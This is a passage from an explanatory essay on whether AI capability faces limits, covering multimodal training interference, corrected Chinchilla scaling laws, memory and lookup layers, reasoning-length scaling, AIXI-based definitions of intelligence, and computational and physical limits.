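If C is 0.1 and competition adds 0.3 to the average loss, joint training raises the loss by 0.2. If a larger model and more data reduce the effect of competition to 0.05, joint training lowers the loss by 0.05. The competition barrier is the point at which the effect of competition equals C. For speech and text, the formula predicted that a model with 28.35 billion parameters, trained on 45.12 billion tokens, would reach the barrier with the least compute. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier. This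 was a demanding test because they had fitted the formula only to models with 6.7 billion parameters or fewer.

The joint model matched two separate models, each of the same size, which together had twice as many parameters. But the formula uses the average loss, so one modality could get worse while the other improves enough to make up for it.

The successful model had also read fewer than two tokens per parameter, so it can't have been close to full. Crossing the barrier therefore shows that a very large model with little training can learn speech and text together without doing worse overall, but not that it could keep doing so until its storage ran out. Competition below the barrier may also have come from the training process. In a smaller model that learned speech and text, the loss on speech stopped falling for about 15,000 steps while the overall loss kept falling. Such pauses were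 less common in larger models.

### Text with images and video

In 2026, several larger studies found that adding visual data did little or no damage to language ability. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and another on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of video. The model trained with video predicted ordinary web text slightly better than the text-only model, but did slightly worse on a separate collection that was less like the training text.

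This model's design made conflict less likely because part of the network had separate layers for text and visual data, so that 1.5 billion of its 2.3 billion parameters were active for any one token. In another experiment, Tong and colleagues replaced shared layers with separate ones, and text prediction improved by about 0.07 bits per token. Text and visual data could have interfered with each other in the shared layers, but the improvement could also have come from the parameters that the separate layers added.

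Training on pictures with captions harmed text prediction more than training on video without text. Tong and colleagues suspect that the captions were responsible, because their language differs from ordinary web text. They found that captions less similar to web text did more harm, which supports this explanation. If they are right, most of the harm came from learning two kinds of writing together rather than from learning images alongside text.

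They also found clear evidence of transfer. Models trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of text, video or captioned pictures all answered such questions better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of questions about images. The total was the same, so the benefit can't have come from extra training.

In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models that used between 71 million and 3 billion parameters for each token. All the models were trained on 250 billion tokens of text, and some were also trained on up to 75 billion tokens of pictures and accompanying text. The added data made little difference to average scores on 16 tests of language, knowledge, mathematics and programming.

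Learning from pictures did improve spatial reasoning in tasks presented entirely in words, such as finding a way through a maze. The gain was marginal in models with 71 or 128 million active parameters but grew substantially as model size increased to 3 billion. Smaller models may have lacked the capacity to connect what they had learned from pictures to written questions, or they may have been too weak at the task for a difference to show.

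As in the video experiment, the models with visual data got more training in total. Wu and colleagues therefore estimated how much computation a model needs to reach a given loss on text. A model trained with 3 visual tokens for every 10 text tokens needed 16.9 percent more computation than one trained only on text. With 1 visual token for every 10 text tokens, it needed 4.7 percent more.

If text-only training takes 100 units of computation to reach a given level of language performance, the mixture with more visual data takes about 117. Since text and visual tokens are in a ratio of 10 to 3, about 90 of these units go to text and 27 to visual data. The 27 units therefore replace about 10 units of training on text. The visual data help with language, but training on more text would have achieved the same result with less computation. Some of the help may come from the text that accompanies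 the pictures.

The finding that visual data do not harm language depends on adding computation for the visual data. If a developer keeps the total computation fixed and uses some of it to train on pictures, the loss on text rises. This would happen even in a model with unlimited storage, because less computation would be left for training on text.

Some of the models probably also had spare capacity. The model that learned from text and video was trained on about 450 tokens per parameter, compared with about 17,000 in pretraining for the English and Spanish models with the least spare capacity in the study by Marek and colleagues. Spare capacity is a weaker explanation for the smallest model in the study by Wu and colleagues, which was trained on more than 4,500 tokens per active parameter without a visible drop in its average score. However, its inactive experts added storage, and an average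 over 16 tests can hide small losses.

### Why sound suffers most

Speech and other audio gave the clearest sign of competition in a study of 268 training runs. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, trained mixture-of-experts models with 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters on text, images and audio, separately and in various combinations. They replaced the number of parameters N in the scaling law with an effective number for each modality,

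N × e^(c(1 − h)),

where h is the modality's share of the training tokens. If a model learns only from audio, h is 1 and the effective number for audio is simply N. If c is negative, the effective number falls as other data take up more of the mixture.

All three modalities had a negative c. The table shows the effect on a modality that makes up 10 percent of the training data. The last column, calculated from the formula, gives the increase in model size that would bring the effective number back up to N.

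| Modality | c | Effective parameters at a 10% share | Increase in size needed to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | −0.46 | 0.66N | 1.5 times |
| Images | −0.85 | 0.47N | 2.1 times |
| Audio | −1.87 | 0.19N | 5.4 times |

In such a mixture, the size of a model with 8 billion parameters would limit its audio predictions as much as if it had only about 1.5 billion. This effective number comes from fitting losses, and nobody has identified a corresponding set of parameters inside the model, so it doesn't mean that the other 6.5 billion are reserved for text and images.

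A shortage of storage can't explain the whole penalty for audio. Three separate models, one for each modality, would have 3N parameters in total, and in principle a single network of about that size could contain all three side by side. If audio needs 5.4N in a shared model, part of the loss must come from how the model is built or trained. For audio in this mixture, a separate model would also need fewer parameters.

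Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the penalty may arise because text, images and audio all had to share the same experts. When they looked at which experts processed which tokens, they found no division by modality. The model that Tong and colleagues examined had developed many specialised experts, most of them for text. Having 256 experts, compared with 16 in the models that also learned audio, may have made it easier to keep modalities separate, but this is only a guess because the studies differ in many other ways.

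The law also adjusts the amount of data by multiplying each modality's token count by e^(v × h), where h is now the share of another modality and v measures how that modality affects it. A negative v means interference and a positive v means transfer. The effect of images on audio was the strongest (v = −0.795). If images make up 30 percent of the training tokens, every 100 audio tokens count as only about 79. Text had a much weaker effect on audio (−0.102), while text and images interfered with each other about equally (−0.56 and −0.58).

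Audio seemed to help text and images slightly, but the estimates varied so much that Khandelwal and colleagues treat the effect as negligible in their adjustment for data. Their formula for effective parameters, however, depends on the total share of data from other modalities, whichever they are, so replacing half of a text model's data with audio would reduce its effective size as much as replacing half with images. They tried a separate capacity term for each pair of modalities, but it fitted their limited data too closely to give reliable predictions.

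A single number for how two modalities interact can also hide opposite effects. Khandelwal and colleagues measured image understanding and image generation separately, and found that text helped with understanding (v = 0.40) but interfered with generation (v = −0.72). Text helps more with understanding because describing a picture requires language. Whether two skills compete may therefore depend on the task the model uses them for.

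Khandelwal and colleagues tested the law by predicting nine losses in three further runs, one of them with a 12.6-billion-parameter model. Eight predictions were within 2.6 percent of the measured values. This is good evidence that the law describes models of this design, but they expect its numbers to change with other designs and other ways of turning images and sound into tokens.

### Examples that connect two skills

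Two modalities may also fail to help each other because the training data never pair them. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, point out that earlier studies that added unpaired data, such as text without pictures, also increased the total amount of data. They therefore kept the total fixed and varied how many examples contained both modalities.

In one experiment, a small network received pictures and recordings of digits and had to give four answers. One answer was in the picture only, one in the recording only, and one in both. The fourth was the last digit of the sum of a number in the picture and a number in the recording. For a 7 in the picture and a 5 in the recording, the answer was 2. Neither number alone gives any clue to this answer.

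Extra pictures without sound, or recordings without pictures, helped with the first three answers but never with the sum. Error on the sum stayed at chance until the network had seen roughly 2,900 different pairs, and often many more. A developer who saw no improvement might conclude that the network was too small, when it only lacked suitable examples.

The order of the training examples mattered too. When Ma and Narayanan presented all the pairs first and the unpaired examples afterwards, the network learned the sum and then forgot it. It learned the sum best when they mixed paired and unpaired examples throughout training.

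## What finite capacity implies for scaling

A larger model, or one with extra memory, can store more facts. The effect on skills is less regular. In one recent study, larger models solved longer problems, but the length they could handle grew more slowly than their size, which shows diminishing returns rather than a ceiling.

### What each view predicts

On the fixed-budget view, storage limits how many facts a full model can know. If each parameter holds c bits and each rare fact takes f bits, a model with N parameters can know at most cN/f rare facts, so doubling N doubles the limit. The limit does not depend on the amount of training text, so training a full model for longer should not help. Scores on obscure facts rose with model size but not over time at a fixed size. Both results fit the predictions, though the second could have explanations other than a lack of storage.

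On the shared-structure view, the number of parameters a model needs should grow more slowly than the range of material it covers. Languages fit this prediction, since covering four times as many languages takes only about 1.4 times the parameters.

The training-method view predicts that forgetting depends more on how developers train a model than on its size. Marek and colleagues compared the two effects by pretraining models of various sizes on educational web text and then training them on mathematical text. Among models with the same loss after pretraining, larger ones forgot less. Replay made a much bigger difference than size and removed most of the forgetting.

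On the external-limits view, making a model larger should stop improving it once it reaches a limit set by the task. For predicting text, that limit is the irreducible loss, and a published scaling law gives an estimate of how close models come to it.

### A scaling law with numbers

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with up to about 16 billion parameters, then used the results to design a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original formula fitted them poorly. Their corrected version is

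L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The loss L is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For 7 billion parameters, N^0.3478 is about 2,655, so the size term is 482.01/2,655, or 0.18 nats. The table gives the results in bits per token.

| Parameters | Size term, corrected fit | Size term as a share of irreducible loss | Size term, original fit |
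|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.262 | 10.0% | 0.268 |
| 70 billion | 0.118 | 4.5% | 0.123 |
| 700 billion | 0.053 | 2.0% | 0.056 |

The irreducible loss is 2.62 bits per token in the corrected fit and 2.44 in the original. Each tenfold increase in model size divides the size term by about 2.2, so the first increase lowers the loss by 0.144 bits per token and the second by 0.065. By this formula, making a 700-billion-parameter model larger would lower its loss very little.

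Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit was wrong for two reasons. The program that searched for the best constants stopped too early, and they rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. The original constants implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected constants imply about 20, which matches the ratio they had used to train Chinchilla.

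The correction barely changes the size terms, but it raises the irreducible loss by 0.18 bits, which is more than the size term of a 70-billion-parameter model. The distance between a model and the limit is therefore much less certain than it appears from the table's decimals.

The figures for 70 and 700 billion parameters are also extrapolations. For each of four published sets of training runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for other constants that fitted the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When extrapolated far beyond the data, equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in how much computation they predicted a model would need to reach a given loss. The advice on tokens per parameter is more robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that three ways of counting the models' parameters,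 which differ by up to 15.2 percent, all give about 20 tokens per parameter.

### Why the irreducible loss is not a ceiling on intelligence

Hoffmann and colleagues say that the constant term should correspond to the entropy of natural text, which is how unpredictable text is even for an ideal predictor. A loss of 2.62 bits is equivalent to choosing among about six equally likely tokens, but this is an average, and predictability varies widely. Many names could follow "my sister's name is", while a correct text can continue in only one way after "17 × 24 =". Where only one continuation is possible, it adds nothing to the irreducible loss, so any errors a model makes there are part of the reducible loss, which better models can lower.

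A small fall in the average loss can also reflect a large gain in ability. Going from 70 to 700 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 65 bits per thousand tokens. A token that the model gave a probability of one half adds one bit to the loss, so this reduction would be enough to raise the probability of 65 such tokens in every thousand from one half to one. The formula doesn't show whether the model gets better at predicting arithmetic or punctuation.

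The loss measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, including their mistakes, so a model that predicts text perfectly would not necessarily solve problems perfectly. A system trained with reinforcement learning to give correct answers could outperform the people who wrote the text without predicting their words any better.

The irreducible loss on a text depends on the context available to the model. Majumdar divides this loss into a part that more context can remove and a part that remains whatever the context. For example, if an earlier email mentions the name of the writer's sister, a model with that email in its context can use it to predict the name. Adding parameters or training data removes neither part. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte for its test text with 512 bytes of context, compared with 0.638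 for the best model it measured. The floor could be lower with more context.

The estimated irreducible loss also depends on the formula used. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) found a substantial irreducible loss with the Chinchilla formula but one close to zero with the Farseer law. The paper argues that a value near zero makes sense because a long enough passage occurs only once in a finite collection of text, so its continuation in that collection is certain. But this argument concerns a fixed collection, which a model could memorise, and new text would still be partly unpredictable.

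If models get very close to the irreducible loss, the scaling law will become less useful to developers choosing a model size and an amount of data. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) points out that with enough computation, all combinations of the two end up with nearly the same loss. The resulting models could still differ in what they can do.

### The price of a small model

Training computation grows roughly with N × D, but running costs grow only with N, so a developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model for longer. The table uses the corrected formula to estimate what smaller models would need to match the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, assuming enough fresh text of the same quality.

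| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training computation | Running cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 810 | 3.3 | 0.29 |
| 7 billion | No amount is enough | – | – | 0.1 |

Halving the model halves the compute needed to run it but takes 30 percent more training compute, which is worthwhile for a heavily used model. Further reductions require larger increases in training compute. The 7-billion-parameter model can never match the 70-billion-parameter model, however much data it is trained on, because its size term alone (0.262 bits) exceeds the larger model's size and data terms combined (0.226 bits). The original experiments used at most 500 billion tokens, so the lower rows are rough estimates.

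The table doesn't show how hard each model is to update later. Two models may perform equally well at release, but the smaller, cheaper one is likely to be harder to update without forgetting, because long training brings a small model closer to saturation.

It is uncertain how much harder this becomes for models of practical size. The clearest case of saturation was a 6-million-parameter model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, far more than the 810 in the table. Developers can also reduce the problem without a larger model. Marek and colleagues found that pretraining with a high learning rate and then fine-tuning with a low one reduced forgetting.

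### Storage that costs little computation

In an ordinary model, doubling the storage doubles the computation, but a mixture-of-experts model can add storage with little extra computation because each token uses only some of the experts. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained such models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. With the number of active experts held constant, adding experts kept improving results on trivia questions and a commonsense test. Results on school mathematics problems improved at first and then got worse, even though the loss on ordinary text continued to fall. Neither reinforcement learning nor more computation when answering removed this difference.

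The decline in mathematics may reflect a shortage of training data rather than stored facts pushing out reasoning. All the models were trained on 125 billion tokens, so those with more experts had fewer tokens per parameter. Nakamura and colleagues found that reasoning was best at around 20 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio 125 billion tokens are enough for only about 6 billion parameters. More data might therefore help the larger models reason better too. Using more experts for each token also improved mathematics, which suggests that reasoning depends more on active computation than recalling trivia does.

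Memory layers and lookup tables go further by adding parameters that do almost no computation. In *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), Berges, Oğuz and colleagues added up to 128 billion memory parameters to models with up to 8 billion ordinary ones, and found the largest gains on factual tasks. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), researchers at Apple gave a 160-million-parameter model access to a memory bank of 4.6 billion parameters. The model fetched only 18 million of these at a time, chosen to suit the text, and performed about as well as an ordinary model more than twice its size. Total storage was nearly thirty times that of the small model alone, so parameters in the bank improved average performance much less than the same number of ordinary parameters would have. The bank helped most with rare knowledge.

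*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that a lookup table can also improve reasoning. In its design, called Engram, a fixed rule turns the last two or three tokens into the addresses of entries in a large table. The model fetches these entries and uses the wider context to decide how much weight to give them. For example, the table might have entries for "Princess of Wales", a phrase whose meaning an ordinary model has to work out over several layers.

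Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, of which 3.8 billion were active for any token. One was an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. In the other, a table of 5.7 billion parameters replaced 17 of the 72 experts that the model could choose from in each layer. The model with the table scored 1.9 points higher on trivia questions and 0.2 points higher on a test of less popular facts, but 5.0 points higher on a set of hard reasoning tasks and 2.4 points higher on competition mathematics.

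The likely explanation is that the table spares the early layers from recognising common names and phrases. Internal states at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the ordinary one, so more layers remained for harder work. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table, the model kept only 29 to 44 percent of its performance on factual tests but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension. Some of the loss may come from the disruption itself, because the model had never trained without the table, but that probably doesn't explain all of it, given the large gap between the two kinds of test.

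The benefit has limits. Smaller models did best when the table got only 20 to 25 percent of the inactive parameters, and giving it too many left too few experts for reasoning. Enlarging the main model's table to 18.5 billion parameters raised both factual scores again but lowered scores on two programming tests by about 2 points. Cheng and colleagues attribute the mixed results to too little training. *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (2026) also found mixed effects from this kind of memory on biology and chemistry problems, and recommends using it selectively.

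Such tables slow a model only slightly. The addresses depend only on the input tokens, so a computer can fetch the entries in advance from ordinary memory, which is much more plentiful than the memory on the processors that run the model. A table with 100 billion parameters slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by 2.8 percent.

Retrieval removes the limit on stored facts, because the model looks them up in a database or a collection of documents. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which retrieval succeeded on less popular facts that models could not recall from their parameters. Written notes work similarly, but the model writes the text itself and rereads it later. In both cases, the model still needs the skill to search for the right text and reason about it. Notes can also help with a skill directly, such as when the model writes down a running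 total during a long addition, but they don't make every step reliable.

### Longer problems and diminishing returns

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) measured how the length of the problems a model can solve depends on the model's size. The study tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all trained to imitate DeepSeek's larger reasoning model R1. One task was to add up a list of 2 to 500 whole numbers, each from 0 to 100. The others were to check whether brackets matched, decide whether a string contained an even number of ones, and find the item at a given position in a list. The models could write up to 75,000 tokens per problem, including both the working and the answer.

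The share of correct answers fell roughly exponentially as problems got longer. Leaving aside lucky guesses and errors on the very shortest problems, the chance of success is

e^(−n/ν),

where ν is a length that depends on the model. At n = ν the chance is about 37 percent, and at twice that length it is about 14 percent. For addition, ν was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. This is the pattern we would expect if a model had a constant chance of going wrong with each number, of about 4 percent for the smallest model and 0.3 percent for the largest.

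Across the five models, ν grew roughly as N^0.69. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplied the manageable length by about 1.6, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 1.8. A model would need about 2.7 times the parameters to double the length, and about 28 times to increase it tenfold. The best estimates for the other three tasks also implied less-than-proportional growth. Larger models were more reliable, but they did not consistently need fewer tokens to reach a correct answer.

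Storage is an unlikely cause, because the rule for addition is short and stays the same for longer lists. Laber and colleagues suggest that the relevant measure may be a model's width or depth, which grow more slowly than its number of parameters. Doubling both a network's width and depth gives it about eight times as many parameters. Alternatively, the models may not have learned to write solutions longer than those in their training data. The models also came from two families, Qwen and Llama, so they differed in more than size. The exponent may therefore not apply to other models.

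Diminishing returns like these do not imply a ceiling. If ν keeps growing as N^0.69, it has no maximum, and every doubling of the parameters multiplies it by the same factor of 1.6. With a ceiling, ν would approach a fixed value and the gain from each doubling would shrink towards nothing. The results from these five models do not show this, but they can't rule it out at larger sizes.

The number of parameters required could still set a practical limit. At this rate, handling lists a thousand times longer would take more than 20,000 times the parameters, and nobody would build such a model just to add numbers. A much smaller model could write a short program that adds a list of any length. For this task at least, the rapid growth in parameters is a reason to use a different method, and it gives little evidence about how capable a whole system can become.

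## Limits on intelligence that do not come from storage

Some limits on intelligence would remain even with unlimited storage. Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, some problems have a mathematical minimum on the computation they require, and physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do. Each of these limits applies to a particular task or resource. Intelligence as a whole has a maximum only relative to some way of scoring it, and recent results give no sign that AI has reached a general limit.

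### A maximum by definition

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as how well an agent can achieve goals across a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that exchanges signals with the agent, such as a game or a maze. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and the total reward it pays can never exceed 1. The agent's score is

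Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, μ an environment, V(π, μ) the total reward the agent can expect there, and K(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every such environment that a program can describe.

In Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, each extra bit in an environment's description halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Descriptions of 2, 3 and 10 bits give weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns full reward in the two simple environments and nothing in the third scores 0.375 in total, while a specialist that succeeds only in the third scores about 0.001. Legg and Hutter give the chess computer Deep Blue as an example of a specialist that would score very low despite playing excellent chess.

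Intelligence has a maximum by this measure, and the agent that reaches it is called AIXI. It considers every environment that fits what it has observed so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward over all possible futures. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that even AIXI doesn't get full reward everywhere, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does.

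No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. But Leike and Hutter prove that, under a version of the measure that discounts later rewards, ordinary programs can come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. A program could store AIXI's first k actions for every possible course of events and then act arbitrarily, because the rewards after step k hardly count if k is large. It follows that for every program, some other program scores higher.

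Such a table of actions grows very fast with the number of steps. If the agent can receive only two signals at each step, a table for 20 steps has about a million entries and one for 100 steps has about 10^30. So a machine of fixed size has a best achievable score, while larger machines can keep getting closer to AIXI's.

### How the maximum depends on the scoring

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes K by at most a constant, which matters little when measuring how compressible a long file is. But Leike and Hutter show that the choice of language can matter a great deal for AIXI. They construct a language in which a very short program describes a world that gives no further reward once the agent departs from a fixed routine. An AIXI that takes its weights from this language will stick to the routine as long as it expects more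 than a tiny reward from doing so.

If the routine is to do nothing, this AIXI does nothing, and doing nothing scores close to the maximum for intelligence when measured with that language. With a badly chosen routine, the same construction produces an AIXI that scores close to the minimum when measured with a more ordinary language. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". They regard such languages as unnatural, but nobody they cite has found a principled way to identify a natural one.

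Another defence of AIXI compares agents in each environment separately instead of adding up their scores. According to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter prove that every agent has this property, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards its behaviour and punishes the alternatives.

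An agent's average performance across all describable worlds is also a poor guide to its performance in this one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, and that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth perform better here than AIXI does.

Psychologists also disagree about whether human intelligence is one ability or many. Legg and Hutter describe how Charles Spearman argued for a single general factor because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Louis Thurstone instead proposed seven primary abilities. A compromise that is now popular puts a general factor at the top of a hierarchy of more specific ones.

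If abilities can vary separately, a ranking of systems by overall intelligence depends on how much weight each ability gets. Suppose one system scores 9 in mathematics and 3 in driving, and another scores 5 and 8. With equal weights the second leads 13 to 12, but if mathematics counts double, the first leads 21 to 18. There may be no system that is best at everything, in which case only limits on particular tasks have a definite meaning.

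### The returns to better forecasts

The ceiling on weather forecasting that Heninger and Johnson describe exists because the weather is a chaotic system, in which small errors grow exponentially.

Suppose the error in a temperature forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error exceeds one degree. If the initial measurement is off by a thousandth of a degree, the error passes one degree after ten days, because 2^10 is 1,024. A thermometer a thousand times better extends the forecast to twenty days, and a further thousandfold improvement extends it to thirty. In general,

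useful time = doubling time × log2(tolerable error / initial error).

Heninger and Johnson note that short-range weather forecasts have improved at a roughly steady pace. They guess that this is because exponentially growing computing power has been applied to an exponentially harder problem, and they call this pattern a logarithmic return.

Better reasoning can remove mistakes from a forecast's calculations, but it can't supply measurements that nobody could make. Quantum mechanics rules out perfect precision. If a forecast of some chaotic system started with errors of about 10^−10 metres, the width of an atom, and became useless when they reached a metre, it would last only until the errors had doubled about 33 times.

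This ceiling applies to detailed forecasts. Someone who can't forecast the temperature on one day next year can still predict the average for that month. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed. In some systems, though, even the averages change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson also think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. However, an agent may not need a long forecast if it can keep taking new measurements and adjusting its plans.

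### The least work a calculation requires

Computers, including those that run neural networks, spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the method taught in school takes about n^3 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81 operations. No method can have an exponent below 2, because the answer alone has n^2 entries. According to Alman and Li (2026), before the recent breakthroughs the best method had an exponent of about 2.371, no one had proved a lower bound above 2, and many researchers conjectured that the best possible exponent was 2.

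In autumn 2026 OpenAI lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to 9/4 (2.25), then proved that no method can achieve a lower one. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the proof also gives a bound for every table size from n = 2 upwards: multiplying two n × n tables takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000, this bound is 500 million, compared with a trillion multiplications for the school method. No reasoner, however intelligent, can find a general method that needs only 400 million.

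The result covers exact methods that work for all tables and use only arithmetic on their entries. A table of mostly zeros can take much less work, and so can an approximate answer. A faster computer can do the required work in less time.

A second proof from November 2026 concerns the permanent. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the permanent is ad + bc, while the determinant is ad − bc. For a table with n rows and n columns, the work of computing the determinant grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that the work of computing the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n. The best known methods take roughly 2^n operations, which is about a million for n = 20 and 10^30 for n = 100. The proven minimum is far lower, so better methods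 may still exist.

These results apply to both people and machines, but they give no reason to expect a ceiling near human ability. Human researchers had reached 2.371, which still left room for improvement down to 2.25.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The number of layers in a transformer also limits how many steps it can compute in sequence to predict the next token. That number is fixed, so the transformer can't take more steps for a longer problem, as a person with a notepad can. Each layer processes all positions in the text at once, which suits work that splits into independent parts, such as checking whether a name occurs anywhere in a document.

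A shell game with five cups is harder to split up, because each swap acts on the result of the one before. Suppose a text lists swaps, such as "first and third, then second and fifth", and asks for the final order of the cups. A network can save steps by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, so that a thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, but the network has a fixed number of layers.

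William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can do anything that a transformer with limited numerical precision can do in one pass. Complexity theorists generally expect that no such circuit of practical size can solve the five-cup problem for lists of every length. This limit concerns arbitrarily long lists, so a hundred layers might still be enough for a million swaps if the model learned the shortcut in training.

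Working step by step removes the limit. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, it only has to apply one swap at a time, and every token it writes gives it another pass through the layers. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that with enough written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's length. But training may not teach a transformer to do this, and it may still make mistakes. In the long additions that Laber and colleagues tested, models could write out their working but still failed more often as the lists got longer.

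### Which limits apply to every computer

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that some failures of language models will persist at any scale. Some of its results apply to every computer, but others depend on how people build, train or test a model.

One theorem shows that for any list of models a program can generate, there is a set of questions and correct answers on which every model makes at least one mistake. The proof numbers the models and the questions, then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. The theorem would also apply to people if a program could reproduce their answers.

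The theorem does not produce any question that all possible models must fail. Its "correct" answers come from contradicting the models on a list, so they need not describe anything in the real world. Mohsin and colleagues also point out that a program can compute these answers. A model running that program would get every question right, although it could not have been on the original list.

Mohsin and colleagues extend this result to infinitely many errors per model, but their proof contains a small mistake. It is supposed to return to each model infinitely many times, using the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model comes up only once. The proof works if it instead goes through the models in the order 1, then 1 and 2, then 1, 2 and 3, and so on.

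Mohsin and colleagues' result about the halting problem concerns a more natural question, whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. From this, they infer that a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only 50, adding a table of the right answers to those 50 would produce the program that Turing ruled out.

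This limit applies to every computer, and to people if a computer could in principle carry out their thinking. But a model that is allowed to answer "I don't know" can avoid giving false answers, and it could still be right about almost every program anyone wants to run.

Another theorem concerns the number of examples a model needs to learn m unrelated yes-or-no facts. Apart from a constant factor, Mohsin and colleagues put the minimum at

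(m/ε²) × ln(m/δ),

where ε is the error rate they allow and δ is the chance of missing that target. For a million facts, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1.8 billion examples. But their argument treats a number of examples that is sufficient as if it were necessary. If each example correctly states one fact, chosen at random, about 18 million examples give a 99 percent chance of seeing every fact at least once. A learner that memorised them all would then make no errors, so the factor of 1/ε² does not belong in a minimum.

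Their claim about creativity resembles the claim that skills displace one another. They assume that

accuracy + α × creativity = κ,

where α is a weight and κ is the model's total capacity. It follows that a model can become more creative only by becoming less accurate. But this conclusion is already contained in the assumption that the total is fixed, which they don't derive, and even on this assumption a model with a larger κ could improve at both.

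Other limits in the paper are specific to particular designs. Mohsin and colleagues report that a Llama model trained to read 128,000 tokens at once effectively uses only about 64,000. They attribute this to a shortage of training examples that connect distant words and to methods of encoding word positions that work poorly over long distances. In one collection of text, with windows of 2,048 tokens, fewer than 20 percent of training pairs were more than half a window apart, but the figure would be only 25 percent even if text filled every window. Developers can change both the training text and the encoding.

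Scoring rules can cause errors as well. If a test gives no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so guessing is always the better strategy. A student under the same rule would also do best to guess, and a different rule would remove the incentive.

### Physical limits on machines and brains

Physics limits any device that stores or processes information. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat, which depends on the temperature. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin derived the maximum rate of operations for a given energy, and Jacob Bekenstein the maximum amount of information for a given size and energy. The table gives approximate values for these limits and for the speed of light.

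| Quantity | Physical limit | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to erase one bit at room temperature | 3 × 10^−21 joules | 10^−12 joules per arithmetic operation on an AI chip |
| Signal speed | 3 × 10^8 metres per second | 100 metres per second in the fastest nerve fibres |
| Operations per second with one kilogram of matter | 5 × 10^50 | 10^15 on one AI chip |
| Information in an object with a brain's size and mass | 10^42 bits | 3 × 10^11 bits in a 32-gigabyte model file |

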